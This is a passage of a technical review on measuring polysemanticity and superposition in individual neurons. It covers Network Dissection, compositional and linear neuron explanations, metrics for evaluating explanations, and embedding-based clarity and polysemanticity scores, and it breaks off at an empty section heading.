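# Measuring polysemanticity and superposition in individual neurons

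## Polysemantic neurons and superposed features

An artificial neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector. A neuron is one entry in that list. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image or a passage of French. Many others respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic.

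Polysemantic neurons matter mainly to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could hope to read a network's algorithm off its neurons and the weights between them, but polysemantic neurons prevent this. The leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a layer represents more properties of the input than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. People often treat the two ideas as the same, and the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes confused research proposals that resulted. Polysemanticity is observed in individual neurons, whereas superposition is a claim about how a whole layer stores information, and a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

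### Neurons, features and concepts

The definition of a neuron is partly a convention. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for activations immediately after an elementwise nonlinearity, a function applied to each entry separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, these are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the sublayers that process each position in the text separately. This definition excludes the entries of the residual stream, the running sum that all the layers read from and add to.

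Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* why it makes more sense to ask what a single coordinate means in some layers than in others. If later layers read a vector only through linear maps, we can multiply it by any invertible matrix $M$ and build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that follow. The coordinates change, but the network computes the same function. Nothing singles out one coordinate, so it makes little sense to ask what a coordinate means. An elementwise nonlinearity breaks this symmetry and gives the layer a "privileged basis". Each axis may still represent a mix of features, but it is at least sensible to ask what it means.

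A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the usual model treats it as a direction in the space of activations. With $m$ neurons and $d$ features, the activation vector is

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d,$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on the current input and $w_i$ is its direction, a list of $m$ numbers. The $k$-th number in $w_i$ gives the amount by which neuron $k$ loads on feature $i$. Only this last step is linear. The features themselves, as Elhage and colleagues point out, are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

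The linear model is an assumption that is not safe in every setting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and cite representations that do not fit it. There is also no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and write with one in mind (roughly, a property to which a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron), but they warn against committing to it early.

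A concept is a property that a person or a labelling system can name, like "dog" or "written in Python". Concepts need not correspond to features. In a model from Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on a set of words with no everyday name: most verbs, especially infinitives, but excluding passive verbs, plural root verbs and some past participles.

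### A cat, a car and some prime factors

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a standard example from vision, a neuron that activates strongly for a cat's face, a cat's legs, or the front of a car. As far as anyone can tell, no shared visual property explains why it responds to all three.

Gurnee and colleagues searched the Pythia models for neurons that detect compound words such as "prime factors", where the pair means something that neither word means alone. A good detector should fire on the pair but not when either word appears with a different partner. For each of 21 compounds, they found many individual neurons that passed this test almost perfectly. But when they tested the same neurons on a much wider body of text, the neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model fires on both "prime factors" and "International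 Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant").

The same neuron shows how much an interpretation depends on which inputs one examines. The first inspection used 300 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations fell on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would have thought the neuron responded fairly specifically to German spelling.

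### Rotating a clean code

Mixed responses like these are not enough to determine how the features are arranged in the layer. If a layer has two neurons and two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activation vector is $(f_1, f_2)$, so each neuron carries the value of only one feature.

Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. They become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the two activations become

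$$h_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Activating either feature alone changes both neurons' activations, so anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would report that both are mixed. Yet the feature directions are still orthogonal, and both feature values can be recovered exactly: $f_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $f_2 = (h_2 - h_1)/\sqrt 2$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this example to argue that mixed responses are a property of the coordinate system, whereas the inner products between feature directions stay the same under any rotation.

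The rotation assumes that activations can be negative, which they cannot be after a ReLU. If feature values are never negative, each feature can occur alone, and the layer adds no constant offset, then every entry of every feature direction must be zero or positive. Two such directions are orthogonal only when no neuron loads on both. In such a ReLU layer, a neuron that mixes two features is therefore evidence that their directions overlap, though not that features outnumber neurons. Language models mostly fall outside this case. The Pythia models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, which leaves little room for rotated codes. The gated MLP blocks that Barez and colleagues list for Llama 3 multiply two signals together, and their hidden units can take either sign.

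Five features in the same plane cannot all have directions at right angles to each other, because a plane holds at most two such directions. If five unit vectors point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, with an inner product of 0.31, and vectors two steps apart have an inner product of −0.81. Rotating all five together does not change these numbers. We can read the first feature by projecting the activation vector onto its direction, but if only a neighbouring feature is active, at strength 1, the reading is 0.31 instead of zero. This error is called interference.

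### What a count of features can prove

If a layer has more features than neurons, at least one neuron must be mixed. Suppose there are $m$ neurons and $d > m$ features, each with a nonzero direction. Every direction has at least one nonzero entry, so we can assign each feature to a neuron where its entry is nonzero. Since $d > m$, at least two features share a neuron, and that neuron loads on both.

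Gurnee and colleagues and Barez and colleagues both write that superposition implies polysemanticity. But having more features than neurons guarantees only that at least one neuron carries more than one feature. With three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), for example, the first neuron carries only one. Where a neuron does carry two features, its loading on the second could be too weak for that feature to appear among the inputs that activate the neuron most. The two features might also be closely related, in which case most people would not call the neuron polysemantic. These gaps matter less when there are many times more features than neurons, which is the case Gurnee and colleagues have in mind, because the average neuron must then load on several features.

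Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The rotated pair has two features and two neurons, and both neurons respond to both features. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* adds a case in which mixing is a sensible way to compute. A small ReLU network that learns to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ can approximate the squares of $x + y$ and $x - y$ and take the difference. One of its neurons then fires when either $x$ or $y$ is large, which looks polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. One could argue that $x + y$ is the real feature, so the example also shows that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how "feature" is defined. Training can also produce polysemantic neurons in layers that have more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

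According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a real network. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* says that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of observed polysemanticity, but acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of the alternatives in a real model. Superposition is also harder to demonstrate than polysemanticity. According to Gurnee and colleagues, polysemanticity is a local notion that one neuron can demonstrate, while superposition is global, so showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than there are neurons.

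### Superposition as two conditions

"More features than dimensions" leaves open what it takes to represent a feature. One can write down as many directions as one likes in a small space, and that does not make the values along them readable. Shi and colleagues therefore adopt a stricter definition from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

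1. Interference: the direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
2. Recoverability: a single decoder, the same one for the whole set, reads every feature's value back from the activation vector with $R^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$.

Here $R^2$ is one minus the ratio of the decoder's average squared error on that feature to the feature's variance. A score of 1 means the decoder recovers the feature perfectly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

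The rotated pair does not meet the interference condition because its directions are orthogonal. Two independent features along the same direction overlap as much as possible, but they do not meet the recoverability condition at any tight tolerance because the decoder receives only their sum.

Anyone claiming that a feature is recoverable should also state which decoders are allowed. Shi and colleagues show this with two features in a single dimension. Each feature independently takes the value 1 with probability $p$ and is otherwise 0. The features point in opposite directions, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder treats a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. It errs only when both are present and cancel, which gives $R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.95 when each feature appears 5% of the time. The best linear decoder has an $R^2$ of 0.5 however rare the features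 are. With a tolerance of 0.1, a ReLU decoder therefore recovers both features while no linear decoder recovers either, so a feature that fails a linear test may still be represented.

As written, the two conditions don't require more features than dimensions, so two overlapping features in a layer of ten neurons could satisfy them. Shi and colleagues address this with a separate quantity, the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that jointly meet both conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. Superposition in the full sense, with more recoverable features than dimensions, means a packing degree above 1.

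Gurnee and colleagues report what they believe is the first example in a real language model of polysemantic neurons that together encode a feature. Three neurons in one layer each fire on "social security" but also on many other things, some of which activate them more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed. This is good evidence that a feature can be recovered from polysemantic neurons, but it does not show how many features the layer represents with its neurons.

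### When are two concepts unrelated?

The discussion so far depends on what counts as "unrelated". Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to different things with a shared meaning. Their example is a cutlery neuron that fires for knives, forks and spoons. A polysemantic neuron responds to things with no shared meaning, such as dice and poetry. They admit that this distinction is subjective for now and leave a formal definition to future work.

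Other papers also use these terms inconsistently. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, which fire for many types of feature, and reserves "polysemantic" for those whose features are unrelated. *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) applies "multi-faceted" to any neuron that activates for images from various classes, which would cover both the cat-and-car neuron and the cutlery neuron.

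Studies that need to classify neurons adopt a working definition of polysemanticity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept, without testing whether the concepts are related. The researchers selected the 30% of neurons most active for each class in a dataset and compared the selections. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the selections for the two classes of the IMDB film-review dataset overlapped by more than 60%, well above the roughly 30% expected from two random selections of that size. But the two classes are favourable and unfavourable reviews, and a neuron that responds to any talk about films would be salient for both.

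*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) can give a neuron several labels, but drops the lower-ranked ones when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.81. It measures similarity with CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in one vector space. Barez and colleagues require two distinct concepts that both produce large activations. They also require causal evidence that intervening on those activations changes the network's behaviour in ways associated with both concepts.

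The cutlery neuron is faceted by Gurnee and colleagues' definition but polysemantic under the salience rule. Under the CLIP rule, its status depends on how similar CLIP's representations of "fork" and "spoon" are, and the causal rule requires an experiment to classify it. Inputs can also be related in ways that people overlook. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions camera artefacts that link otherwise unconnected images, though its author doubts that hidden correlations explain the clearest cases in language models. There is no agreed definition of "unrelated", so every score depends on a chosen one, and the choice of which concepts the score can detect is part of that definition.

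Existing measurements fall into two families. The first measures what a neuron responds to: a researcher runs data through the network, collects the inputs that activate the neuron, and scores how many concepts they contain or how alike they are. This works on any trained network, but it requires a rule for deciding what counts as related, and finding that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs does not establish whether any feature directions overlap. The second family measures how feature directions overlap, for example through feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension that one feature receives. This requires no judgement about meaning, but it does require the feature directions. In a toy model, these are the columns of a weight matrix, while in a large language model researchers can only estimate them.

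## Scoring a neuron against a list of labelled concepts

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to compare its activations with concepts that people have marked in a set of images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure that most later work builds on. The procedure applies to convolutional networks, image models that slide the same small filters across the whole picture. A neuron here is one filter's output, which for each image is a map of activations with one value per position.

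### Network Dissection step by step

The method needs images in which somebody has marked where each concept appears. Zhou and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

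For each neuron, the procedure is then:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. These pixels form the neuron's mask, $M$.
4. For each concept $c$, compare the mask with the set $L_c$ of pixels that carry the label, using the intersection over union (IoU):

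$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{|M \cap L_c|}{|M \cup L_c|}$$

5. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If its score is above 0.04, call the neuron a detector for that concept.

An IoU of 1 means the two regions coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap. The counts cover the whole dataset except images with no labels of the concept's type.

A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because the size of the mask limits the scores a neuron can reach. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 20%, their IoU cannot exceed 0.5/20, or 0.025, even if the neuron never fires on anything else. Scores for very rare concepts are also limited, because these concepts can fill only a small part of the mask. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that moving the cut-off changes how many neurons qualify as detectors. They found that the ranking of different networks stayed the same, which is enough for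 comparing networks but not for counting the concepts a particular neuron responds to.

Network Dissection notes that one neuron might detect several concepts, but it keeps only the top label for each neuron. Suppose a neuron scores 0.12 for "cat" and 0.08 for "car". Network Dissection reports a cat detector, just as it would if the neuron scored nothing for "car". The summary for a layer counts the different top labels among its neurons, so it also leaves out the second label.

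This choice was reasonable because Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure how well single neurons line up with human concepts. They showed that rotating a layer's activations can destroy this alignment without making the layer any less useful for telling images apart. This fits the earlier point that mixed responses depend on the choice of axes.

### From one label to a count

The discarded information is easy to recover because step 4 already gives a score for every pair of neuron and concept. The simplest count for a neuron is how many concepts have an IoU with it above some cut-off.

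As an illustration, take a neuron with these invented scores for five concepts: cat 0.12, car 0.08, wheel 0.05, dog 0.03 and grass 0.02.

| Cut-off | Concepts above it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | cat | 1 |
| 0.06 | cat, car | 2 |
| 0.04 | cat, car, wheel | 3 |
| 0.025 | cat, car, wheel, dog | 4 |
| 0.01 | all five | 5 |

The neuron is monosemantic at a cut-off of 0.10 and responds to five things at 0.01. Nothing about the neuron has changed.

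An effective count avoids the cut-off by giving weaker concepts less weight. First divide each score $s_c$ by the total to get shares $p_c$ that add up to 1. Two common formulas are the exponential of the entropy and the participation ratio:

$$N_{\text{ent}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c\Big), \qquad N_{\text{PR}} = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}.$$

Both measures give $n$ when $n$ concepts have equal scores and the rest have zero. In the example the shares are 0.40, 0.27, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.07, so the entropy gives 4.2 concepts and the participation ratio gives 3.7. The participation ratio is lower because squaring the shares reduces the influence of the small ones.

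A real concept list has many entries with tiny scores, which inflate effective counts. If we add 1,192 concepts to the example, to match the size of Broden, and give each an IoU of 0.001, the participation ratio rises to about 86 and the entropy count to about 630. Somebody then has to decide which scores are noise, which means choosing a cut-off again. Effective counts also ignore how good the matches are. If we divide all five original scores by ten, the neuron no longer detects anything by the 0.04 rule, but both effective counts stay the same.

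Neither kind of count depends on whether the concepts are related. Wheels are parts of cars, so the count of three at the usual cut-off arguably describes two things. A neuron that responds only to the legs of black cats could pass the cut-off for "cat", "leg" and "black" and so get a count of three, although most people would call it monosemantic. Turning a count of labels into a measure of polysemanticity therefore requires some rule for merging labels that belong together.

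### Logical combinations of concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaced the single label with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula picks out a set of pixels just as a label does, so IoU can score it too. Because there are far too many formulas to try them all, Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length.

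They applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. Network Dissection, which uses one concept per neuron, gave a mean IoU of 0.059. Formulas of up to ten concepts raised it to 0.099, and longer formulas added little. One neuron's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other venues but excluded football fields and railings, had an IoU of 0.17. The neuron seems to detect sports fields in general.

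Counting the terms joined by OR can overstate the number of concepts a neuron responds to. The sports-field neuron's formula has eight such terms but only one sensible meaning. The images for another neuron showed that it responds to vertical rails. The dataset has no label for these, and the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a clear case of polysemanticity. Terms joined by AND or AND NOT shouldn't add to the count, because they narrow a concept already in the formula.

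Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 neurons by eye, along with their ten-concept formulas. They found that 69% had learned some meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 28 had formulas whose words had no obvious connection, like the vertical-rails detector's. Judging from the words alone would probably have counted many of these as polysemantic, and the figure could have been much higher than 31%. The sample is also so small that chance alone could move the figure by about eight percentage points either way, and it comes from one layer of one network.

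The length of a formula isn't a measurement either. The researcher sets the maximum beforehand, as Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy*, a paper on evaluating neuron explanations. And it does not take much for another concept to get in. Suppose we add a concept with OR, and its pixels don't overlap with those the formula already covers. It brings some hits (pixels where the neuron fires) and some extras (pixels where it doesn't). A little algebra shows that the IoU rises whenever

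$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{extras}} > \text{current IoU}.$$

When the current IoU is 0.059, adding a new concept improves the formula if the neuron fires on just 6% of that concept's pixels. That is well above the 0.5% we would expect for an unrelated concept, but far too low for the neuron to detect the concept reliably.

Mu and Andreas looked only at the top 0.5% of activations in their image network. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, 2023) split a neuron's activations into several ranges and searched for a formula for each, which can reveal concepts that produce only moderate activations. Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it may discard a partial formula that would have scored well once extended. La Rosa and Gilpin (*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, 2025) gave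 the first algorithm guaranteed to find the best formula, in time comparable to an exhaustive beam search. They found that 10–40% of earlier beam-search explanations were suboptimal when the concepts overlapped.

This matters for counting concepts, since one can be missing from a formula only because the search overlooked it. But the guarantee covers only formulas up to a fixed length that add different concepts one at a time using OR, AND and AND NOT. It also concerns only pixel overlap, so the best formula for the vertical-rails neuron would still be a list of seemingly unrelated objects. La Rosa and Gilpin tested convolutional networks and left transformers to future work.

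### Weighted sums of concepts

A formula treats a neuron as either on or off. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that this loses too much information. They set each neuron of ResNet-50, a larger image network, to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, while the half that activated it most accounted for 77%. An explanation of only the strongest activations therefore leaves out nearly all of the neuron's effect.

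Their alternative is to predict the activation itself, as a weighted sum:

$$\text{predicted activation on } x = w_1 P(c_1 \mid x) + \dots + w_u P(c_u \mid x),$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c$. It comes either from the dataset's own labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. A first regression finds promising concepts. A second step adds them one by one, and stops when no candidate raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02, or when there are ten.

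One of their neurons responds to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at high activations and to dogs at lower activations. Network Dissection and two other methods that concentrate on the strongest activations missed the response to dogs.

This approach is useful for counting because the number of concepts depends on the neuron and not only on a preset length. These are the averages for neurons near the end of five networks, using the dataset's own labels. The last two networks are vision transformers.

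| Network | Concepts per neuron | Correlation with actual activations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.4 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.7 | 0.34 |
| VGG-16 | 7.6 | 0.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| ViT-L/32 | 1.5 | 0.19 |

A low concept count is weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic unless the explanation also predicts the neuron well. Oikarinen and Weng attribute the low counts in vision transformers to neurons that tend to be either easy to interpret or very hard, both of which get short explanations. The procedure stops early when no concept predicts a neuron well. This also seems to happen in the first block of ResNet-50, where the average is only 2.0 concepts but the correlation is 0.10.

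High counts can also mislead. Oikarinen and Weng take the long explanations in VGG-16 as a sign of polysemantic neurons, and they may be right, but "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled" count as three concepts even though they arguably share one theme. The count also depends on the tolerance of 0.02, because a second concept that occurs in very few images may not raise the correlation by that much.

Even the better explanations are far from complete. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the activations of ResNet-50 neurons with predictions from the SigLIP version, the average score was 0.07, on a scale where always predicting the neuron's mean scores 0 and a perfect replacement scores 1. They suspect that much of the gap arises because many neurons have no simple explanation. If so, a list of at most ten concepts will undercount the concepts these neurons respond to.

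### Which scores reveal a second concept?

By 2025, researchers were evaluating neuron explanations with many different metrics and rarely justifying the choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that most of these metrics compare the same two lists. One records how strongly the neuron activates on each input, and the other records whether the concept is present. Three of the metrics are enough to show the main problem:

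- Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept.
- Precision is the share of the inputs containing the concept on which the neuron is active.
- IoU is the number of inputs where both hold, divided by the number where at least one does.

(Some papers swap the names "recall" and "precision", because they treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept instead of using the concept to predict the neuron.)

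Their example is a neuron that fires only for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "pet" scores 1 on all three metrics. But "animal" also gets a recall of 1, since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" gets a precision of 1, since the neuron fires on every dog. Only IoU scores "pet" above both other labels, giving "animal" 0.5 and "dog" 0.67.

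Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests, which both start from the correct concept for a neuron and damage its labels at random. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra-labels test marks other inputs as positive until the number of positive labels doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too general. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. The scores can be calculated by hand for an ideal neuron that fires exactly when its concept is present. In the last row, $\gamma$ is the share of inputs that contain the concept.

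| Metric | Correct labels | Half of them missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | $1 - \gamma/2$ | $1 - \gamma$ |

Recall doesn't change in the extra-labels test because it is calculated only from inputs on which the neuron is active. A false label on an inactive input has no effect, and one on an active input can only raise recall. Researchers very commonly show people a neuron's top images and ask whether a description fits. This measures recall, so a vague enough description will always do well.

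Accuracy barely changes when the labels for a rare concept change. If a concept appears in one input out of a thousand, doubling the number of inputs labelled with it lowers accuracy by only 0.001, because the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent on nearly all inputs.

Oikarinen and colleagues then ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. Five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, the closely related F1-score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve failed the test with extra labels. Correlation also failed that test when half the sample consisted of strongly activating inputs, a shortcut that several language-model studies have used. Precision and the difference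 between the neuron's mean activation with and without the concept failed the test with missing labels. Accuracy and Spearman correlation failed both tests. Two other metrics gave mixed results.

The missing-labels test is more relevant to polysemanticity. If a neuron fires for cats or cars, "cat" is a correct explanation with some of its labels missing. "Cat" gets a perfect precision score because the neuron fires for every cat, so precision doesn't reveal the second concept. Recall falls when the cars are left out, but it rises again for any label broad enough to cover both, such as "thing", so it can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. A score that has to reveal a second concept therefore needs to pass both tests.

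Passing both tests is not sufficient, as Oikarinen and colleagues stress. The tests make large changes to the labels, but a second concept may account for only a small part of a neuron's activity. Say cars make up 3% of the inputs on which our neuron fires. Leaving cars out of an otherwise perfect explanation lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.97. Nobody would notice such a drop with real neurons, where scores around 0.1 are normal. The IoU of "car" alone is at most 0.03, so the concept also falls below Network Dissection's cut-off, even if the neuron fires for every car.

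A low score is also ambiguous. If "cat" has an IoU of 0.5, the neuron might also respond to cars, or it might respond to only half of all cats. Precision (the share of cat inputs that activate the neuron) and recall (the share of active inputs that contain a cat) can together separate these cases. Precision is high and recall is low in the first case, and the reverse is true in the second. Low recall shows that the neuron responds to something besides cats, but not what it is. The next step is to look at the active inputs that contain no cat and check whether adding a concept found there improves the IoU.

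Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, mostly from the final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. They checked how consistently each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones. Pearson correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, against 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall. They think correlation benefits from using the full range of activations, which would also help with cases like the snow-and-dog neuron. However, each neuron had a single correct explanation, so we can't infer from the ranking which metric is best at finding a second one.

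## Scoring a neuron by how alike its activating inputs are

A list of labelled concepts can only reveal responses that somebody thought to label, which is why the vertical-rails neuron looked polysemantic. Several newer scores do without a list. They assume that if a neuron responds to one thing, the inputs that activate it should resemble each other. The basic recipe is:

1. Run a set of images through the network and record how strongly each one activates the neuron.
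2. Pass the images through a separate embedding model, which turns each image into a vector. Images with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. Compare the vectors in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, and summarise the results in one number.

Researchers can compute these scores without naming any concepts, but the scores depend on which embedding model they choose, because that model determines which inputs count as related. Common choices are CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without text.

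### An average over all pairs

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score (MS). It is an average similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the neuron's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest activation in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$, then

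$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

The score can range from −1 to 1. One version of the paper prints the number of pairs as the divisor, instead of the total weight. A neuron that fires on very few images would then score close to zero, however alike those images were. The divisor has to be the total weight, because the paper describes a weighted average and reports scores of up to 1.00.

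Pach and colleagues designed the score to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Each latent has an activation on every image, so we can score it like a neuron.

They trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used DINOv2 to measure similarity. In the encoder's last layer, the original coordinates scored 0.01 on average. The latents of an SAE with the same number of dimensions averaged 0.16, and the best latent reached 0.82. About 90% of the latents scored higher than the original coordinates.

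This gap is large, but the original coordinates come from CLIP's residual stream and final projection, which have no privileged basis, so this is not a comparison of latents with neurons.

These coordinates also all score about 0.01, so the score barely distinguishes them from each other, probably because of the rescaling step. If a coordinate's values are spread evenly around an average, a typical image has a rescaled activation near 0.5. The strongest image then counts only about twice as much as a typical one, and the 16 strongest of 50,000 images carry less than 0.1% of the total weight. The score is therefore roughly the average similarity of random photographs, whatever the top images show. Latents avoid this problem because they are zero on most images, and a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive would avoid it for the same reason.

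To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs and took the majority. The score matched the majority answer on 56% of pairs when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, on 85% when they differed by 0.4 to 0.5, and on every pair when they differed by more than 0.8. Overall agreement comes to about 81%, and using CLIP to compute the similarities gives nearly the same figure.

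This is good evidence that the score tracks how coherent a set of images looks. But a set can look incoherent either because it mixes two clear themes or because it has no clear theme, and neither the score nor the question people were asked distinguishes these cases.

### Clarity and polysemanticity

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use separate measures for the two cases. Their clarity measure is the plain average similarity of a neuron's top images, usually 30 of them, cropped to the parts that matter to the neuron. For $n$ images with embeddings $v_i$ of length 1,

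$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} v_i \cdot v_j = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

The second form gives the same number from the average vector, which saves comparing every pair.

For polysemanticity, they split the same images into two clusters with a standard clustering algorithm and add up the vectors in each cluster. The score is one minus the clarity of the two sums. The clarity of two vectors is just their cosine similarity, so for cluster sums $S_1$ and $S_2$,

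$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(S_1, S_2).$$

An invented example shows why the sums help. Suppose one neuron's top 30 images are 15 cats and 15 cars, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.3 across groups. Another neuron's top 30 images share one loose theme, and every pair has a similarity of 0.6. The first neuron has 210 pairs within groups and 225 across them, so its clarity is

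$$\frac{210 \times 0.9 + 225 \times 0.3}{435} = 0.59.$$

The other neuron's clarity is 0.60. MS can't distinguish the two neurons either if the images all activate the neuron equally, because MS then reduces to the same average.

For two clusters of $m$ images each, with similarity $w$ within clusters and $a$ across them, the cosine of the sums is

$$\cos(S_1, S_2) = \frac{m\,a}{1 + (m-1)\,w}.$$

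The cats and cars give 4.5/13.6, or 0.33, so their polysemanticity is 0.67. Splitting the loose group in half gives 9/9.4, or 0.96, so its polysemanticity is 0.04. Adding up the vectors averages out the differences between individual images and keeps what each cluster has in common. Both halves of the loose group share the same theme, so their sums point in almost the same direction.

The two measures can also rise together in real networks. Dreyer and colleagues trained four image networks either to tell animals from objects or to recognise 26 separate classes. In three of the four, the harder task increased both clarity and polysemanticity. For ResNet-34, clarity rose from 0.37 to 0.44 and polysemanticity from 0.85 to 0.92. The top images became more alike on average while the two clusters moved further apart, so anyone measuring only clarity would have seen just an improvement.

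A penalty that encourages sparse activations raised clarity in both ResNet-34 (from 0.45 to 0.60) and VGG-13 (from 0.42 to 0.52). It lowered polysemanticity from 0.92 to 0.67 in ResNet-34, but polysemanticity stayed at 0.83 in VGG-13.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared widely used ImageNet networks. They found higher polysemanticity in narrow networks such as ResNet-18 and suggest that these have too few neurons to keep signals apart. That would be consistent with superposition, but the score alone isn't enough to establish that superposition is the cause.

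*DUNE* (2026) presents a method for disentangling polysemantic neurons and reuses both measures with 30 images and CLIP embeddings. Among the methods compared, its method ranked first on clarity but second on polysemanticity, so which method ranks best depends on the measure used.

### What people saw in the images

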